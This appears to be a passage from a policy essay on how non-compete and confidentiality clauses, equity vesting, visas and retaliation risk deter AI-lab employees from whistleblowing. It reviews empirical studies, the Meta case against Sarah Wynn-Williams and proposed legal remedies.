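*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those with a non-compete clause changed jobs less often and tended to avoid competitors when they did move, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. They searched for jobs as much as other workers and got as many offers, but differed in how they responded when a competitor made an offer. An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), estimated that the clause was a factor in workers turning down about 40% of such offers.

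Workers' beliefs about enforcement mattered much more than state law. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer because of it. That gap shrank sharply after accounting for whether the employer had reminded the worker about the clause. Workers who had been reminded were 39 percentage points more likely to refuse.

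Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think non-competes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce the clauses believed that their state did, compared with about 75% in states that do enforce them. These figures are so close that most people probably just assume a signed contract binds them.

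The effect is far from universal, since about two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never influenced a decision to stay or leave. The survey also can't show that reminders caused refusals, because employers may choose to remind the workers they expect to lose.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with a finance firm that offered short contracts to about 14,000 freelance recruiters. Some contracts, chosen at random, had no non-compete clause, others had one on page seven, and others had one on the first page that the firm also mentioned when it contacted the recruiter. A competing firm then offered work to the recruiters who had taken the job.

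Half of the recruiters who opened the contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. At first the clause had no detectable effect on who accepted the competitor's offer, even when it was on page one. About four weeks later, the first firm sent all its recruiters a routine reminder of their obligations. After that, the clause reduced the share who worked for the competitor by 36% when it was on page one and by 52% when it was on page seven. Whether the recruiter's home state enforced such clauses made no meaningful difference. The researchers had ruled out enforcement in advance, so recruiters gave up work because of a clause that would not be enforced.

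Labs that write to departing staff about their confidentiality duties may silence some of them in the same way, even if the letter is accurate.

### Whether it helps to tell people

Prescott and Starr also told some employees whether their non-compete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they said they would do, but some still counted an unenforceable clause as a reason to turn down a job. They may have doubted the information, felt bound by their promise, or feared a lawsuit they would eventually win.

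Cowgill and colleagues tested a stronger message by having the first firm release some recruiters from their non-competes several months early. Those recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than recruiters still under the clause. This is encouraging for release letters like those OpenAI sent in 2024, because the employer itself gave up the right to sue. A general notice about the law would probably have a smaller effect.

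### How far this carries over to NDAs

None of these studies isolated the effect of an NDA. Every contract in the experiment included one, so there was no comparison group. Only 4% of the recruiters who completed the first firm's task passed any of its confidential résumés to the competitor. The NDA may have restrained the others, or they may have had no reason to share.

Void gag clauses probably deter people at least as much as void non-competes do. A Californian can learn from one sentence that non-competes are void. An NDA is usually valid for most purposes and void only for certain disclosures, so even a well-informed employee may not know whether it can lawfully bar a particular warning. A worker who ignores a non-compete also gets a new salary, while most people who report a danger get nothing, so even a small fear of being sued could stop them.

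But the comparison with non-competes fits disclosures D and E better than A and B. D and E are public or likely to become so, which makes them hard to hide, like a new job, while A and B are confidential tips to an agency. Some people will also accept a large personal risk to prevent mass casualties, as Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

More direct evidence on NDAs comes from Cheng, Li and Yang. Their paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted more safety inspections in states that narrowed NDAs, which fits what Sockin and colleagues found in employer reviews. Specialists interviewed for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, said that broad NDAs deter employees who don't realise that a court would probably refuse to enforce them. Sayidali and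 colleagues cite this as GAO's finding, which is a little too strong, because GAO was relaying interviews with people from six organisations and did not measure the effect. Void gag clauses very likely silence some employees, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Most employers never need to enforce a gag clause. Meta did, and the case shows how quickly private arbitration can work for an employer.

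Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. Within days, Meta obtained an order from an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, who ruled that the company would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. Her publisher, Macmillan, attended and argued that it was not bound by the arbitration agreement in her severance contract. The order stopped her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, but Macmillan could keep selling it.

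Meta said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published", according to Fortune (2025). That overstates what a non-disparagement case can establish, since true statements can also breach the clause.

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California. Her *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of punishing her for disclosures to federal regulators and Congress as well as for the book, and of seeking "untold millions of dollars" that she does not have. The trade publication PPC Land describes the order as a $50,000-per-speech gag. Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* says that the order kept her from engaging with the UK Parliament at all, and that Meta took further legal action after she appeared at the Hay Festival without speaking. These are accounts from her side of the dispute.

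Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) says her lawyers also asked the court to lift the order while the case continued. In August Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The court does not appear to have ruled on her request. On 4 December, Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, treated the order as still in force, which means an emergency measure has lasted more than 20 months.

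Meta's argument about the payout has some merit, because the company paid Wynn-Williams for her promise, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back equity its staff had already earned. But she made the promise when she left in 2017, before she could know how much the public might later want to hear from her. California's Silenced No More Act would have given her a better defence for disclosing anything she reasonably believed was unlawful, but its rule on separation agreements covers only those signed since January 2022. The rule also doesn't cover agreements that lab staff signed before then.

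Despite the order, she testified before a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025, about four weeks after Gowen's ruling (photograph in Ortutay, 2026), and the book became a bestseller. But the order seems to have had a considerable effect on her other speech. In a *Guardian* essay that Wilkins quotes, she wrote, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

Other employees can see what happened to her. Starr and colleagues suggest that a company may be able to influence what its workers believe about enforcement by visibly suing a few who leave. If so, Meta's case could discourage people from speaking even if their own clauses are void and its lawyers have never written to them.

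### Pressures outside the contract

Even if every gag clause disappeared, an employee who spoke could still lose a great deal.

Unvested equity is probably the largest sum most lab staff stand to lose. At the median pay Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity, someone who loses the job with two years of vesting left would give up roughly $490,000 to $635,000 in shares, before any rise in their value. This loss does not depend on a gag clause, because unvested shares normally lapse when the job ends.

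A private lab also has power over vested equity because it controls share sales. That power should now weaken at Anthropic and xAI, because staff with listed shares can sell them on the market once any post-listing restrictions expire. OpenAI keeps that power until it lists its own shares.

Foreign staff face a shorter deadline. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. That period can easily end before the worker can sue, because many federal whistleblower laws require an employee to give the Labor Department 180 or 210 days before going to court.

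A recent lawsuit over layoffs at Meta shows how hard it is to get timely help from a court. Employees alleged that the way Meta used AI to select people for dismissal broke employment and disability laws. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order but left open a later one for workers on Meta-sponsored visas, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. In August, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reported that Orrick thought the workers were unlikely to win that order and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration. The workers were not whistleblowers, but a whistleblower could face the same obstacle if no law overrides the arbitration clause.

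Legal fees can deter employees before any dispute begins. Specialists told GAO that some people may not pay for advice on what their NDA allows. Ganz and Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, tries to help with grants and referrals to lawyers, some of whom work for free. Its Third Opinion service lets lab staff put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

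Damage to a career is harder to insure against. One of GAO's specialists said that some whistleblowers expect retaliation at work, but that blacklisting across their field harms them more. There are only a handful of frontier labs. If one declines to interview a known whistleblower, the applicant will probably never find out why.

An employee may also report to an agency that cannot protect them. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2023 that contract terms impeding its investigations are unenforceable. But GAO notes that the FTC cannot protect its informants from retaliation, and that the Labor Department's whistleblower programme cannot investigate complaints from people punished for going to the FTC. A lab employee who helped with the FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic might have a void NDA and still need another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley or California's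 section 1102.5, to challenge a firing.

### One firing, two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

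Outsiders can't settle the matter from what is public. The timing supports her account, but someone who objects to a product launch can also mistreat colleagues. It would help to know when the male employee complained, whether the managers who made the decision knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. Both explanations could be partly true if the company acted on a real complaint that it would have overlooked in an executive it found less troublesome.

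The law might not help an employee even if her account is right. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so telling management that a launch is unwise would not qualify. Harm to individual children in separate incidents would also fall below SB 53's threshold.

Few retaliation disputes end with an official finding. According to GAO, in fiscal year 2023 the Labor Department found reasonable cause to believe that an employer had retaliated in 23 cases, while 868 ended in settlements. A settlement may be good for the employee, but it usually leaves colleagues not knowing who was right. The OpenAI executive's colleagues don't know who was right either, but they know that she objected and lost her job, which may be enough to make them cautious. Staff were left with much the same uncertainty when the company fired three safety researchers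 in October over alleged leaks, which the researchers deny.

### What labs have promised

Some labs have made promises that go beyond the law, mainly not to punish people who raise concerns and not to use contracts to stop criticism.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation, and the company dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers in 2024. Anthropic was more specific in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and to let people disclose that such a clause exists. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so a departing employee should check the current wording.

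Google DeepMind's promise not to enforce its lifetime clause against former staff is narrower because it did not change existing contracts. Meta and Google both prohibit retaliation in their general codes of conduct. Meta has still enforced a non-disparagement clause against Wynn-Williams, which it can describe as a contract claim rather than retaliation.

The promise not to retaliate is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

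Staff would find it easier to enforce a lab's promise not to sue over criticism than a promise not to fire them for it. If the lab sues after announcing that it would not, the former employee can cite the announcement as a defence. A fired employee has to show that a company policy created a contractual right. California courts sometimes treat personnel policies as part of an employment contract, but a signed agreement that the company may dismiss the employee at any time usually prevails. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court also let an employer withdraw a job security policy after reasonable notice.

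A lab that wanted staff to trust its promise about non-disparagement clauses could put that promise in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking the promise would arguably violate state law. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty, and any employee in California could report the breach under section 1102.5.

Staff also need to know what they have signed and what the company has promised since. A 2015 survey of the finance industry by the University of Notre Dame and Labaton Sucharow, a law firm that often represents whistleblowers, suggests that senior people may feel particularly constrained. *Do Confidentiality Agreements Silence Whistleblowers?* (Today's General Counsel, 2015) reports that 25% of respondents earning $500,000 or more said they had signed a confidentiality agreement that they understood as restricting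 reports of wrongdoing. Many lab researchers earn that much. The survey is old, and its sponsor had an interest in the result, but it would be easy to ask lab staff the same questions.

### Matching remedies to pressures

Each of the main proposed remedies deals with a different reason for staying silent:

| Reason for staying silent | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The employee thinks a void clause is valid | Notice of rights | Some people still hesitate after reading it |
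| The contract still contains the clause | Penalty for including it | People who signed old contracts may not hear of the change |
| The lab can give another reason for a firing | Presumption of retaliation | It lapses after a fixed period, and the lab can rebut it |
| The employee would lose shares | Equity protection | The employee may have to win a case first |

Notices are inexpensive, but their timing matters. The recruiters in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment looked at the clause for only two or three seconds when they signed, and changed their behaviour only after a reminder. Employees would probably give a list of permitted disclosures in a contract just as little attention. Legislators could instead require labs to include the list in every exit letter and every reminder about confidentiality, so that employees read about their rights and duties together. SB 53's option of an annual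 written notice comes fairly close to this, though it covers only some staff.

The research on non-competes more strongly supports penalising employers for including void clauses. Starr and colleagues concluded that lawmakers who want workers to move more freely should reduce the use of non-competes, since making them harder to enforce seemed to do little. If the same is true of gag clauses, a law like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would stop employers from using the clauses as a defence but leave them in contracts, would fail to help many of the people it is meant for. A penalty should come with an order that the employer write to everyone who signed. In its own cases, the Labor Department has a simpler method, which is to refuse to approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint, and keep investigating, unless the agreement leaves the employee free to report to the government.

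A presumption of retaliation would help someone like the fired OpenAI executive more, if the law covered her concerns. OpenAI would have to produce evidence for its explanation, which is fair because it has the records. The presumption is less useful against slow retaliation, such as a smaller equity grant at the next annual review. A lab could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, when it would no longer apply.

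Equity protection matters most to people who have already decided that the law is on their side and are weighing what they could lose by speaking. Sayidali and colleagues' proposal to treat taking back equity as retaliation would address the threat OpenAI made in 2024, but someone fired before their shares vest might still wait years for compensation. Legislators could further reduce the pressure to stay silent by letting shares keep vesting while a credible claim is pending, just as some laws provide for temporary reinstatement.

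Ganz and Koch think the belief that nobody will act on a report deters whistleblowers more than anything else. They give no figures for this in their guide, but it is plausible for AI, where most American agencies can do little about a danger that breaks no law. They recommend deadlines like those in the EU, where the recipient of a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. A deadline would let an employee find out fairly soon whether anyone was looking into the warning, though it can't make an agency competent or give it new powers.
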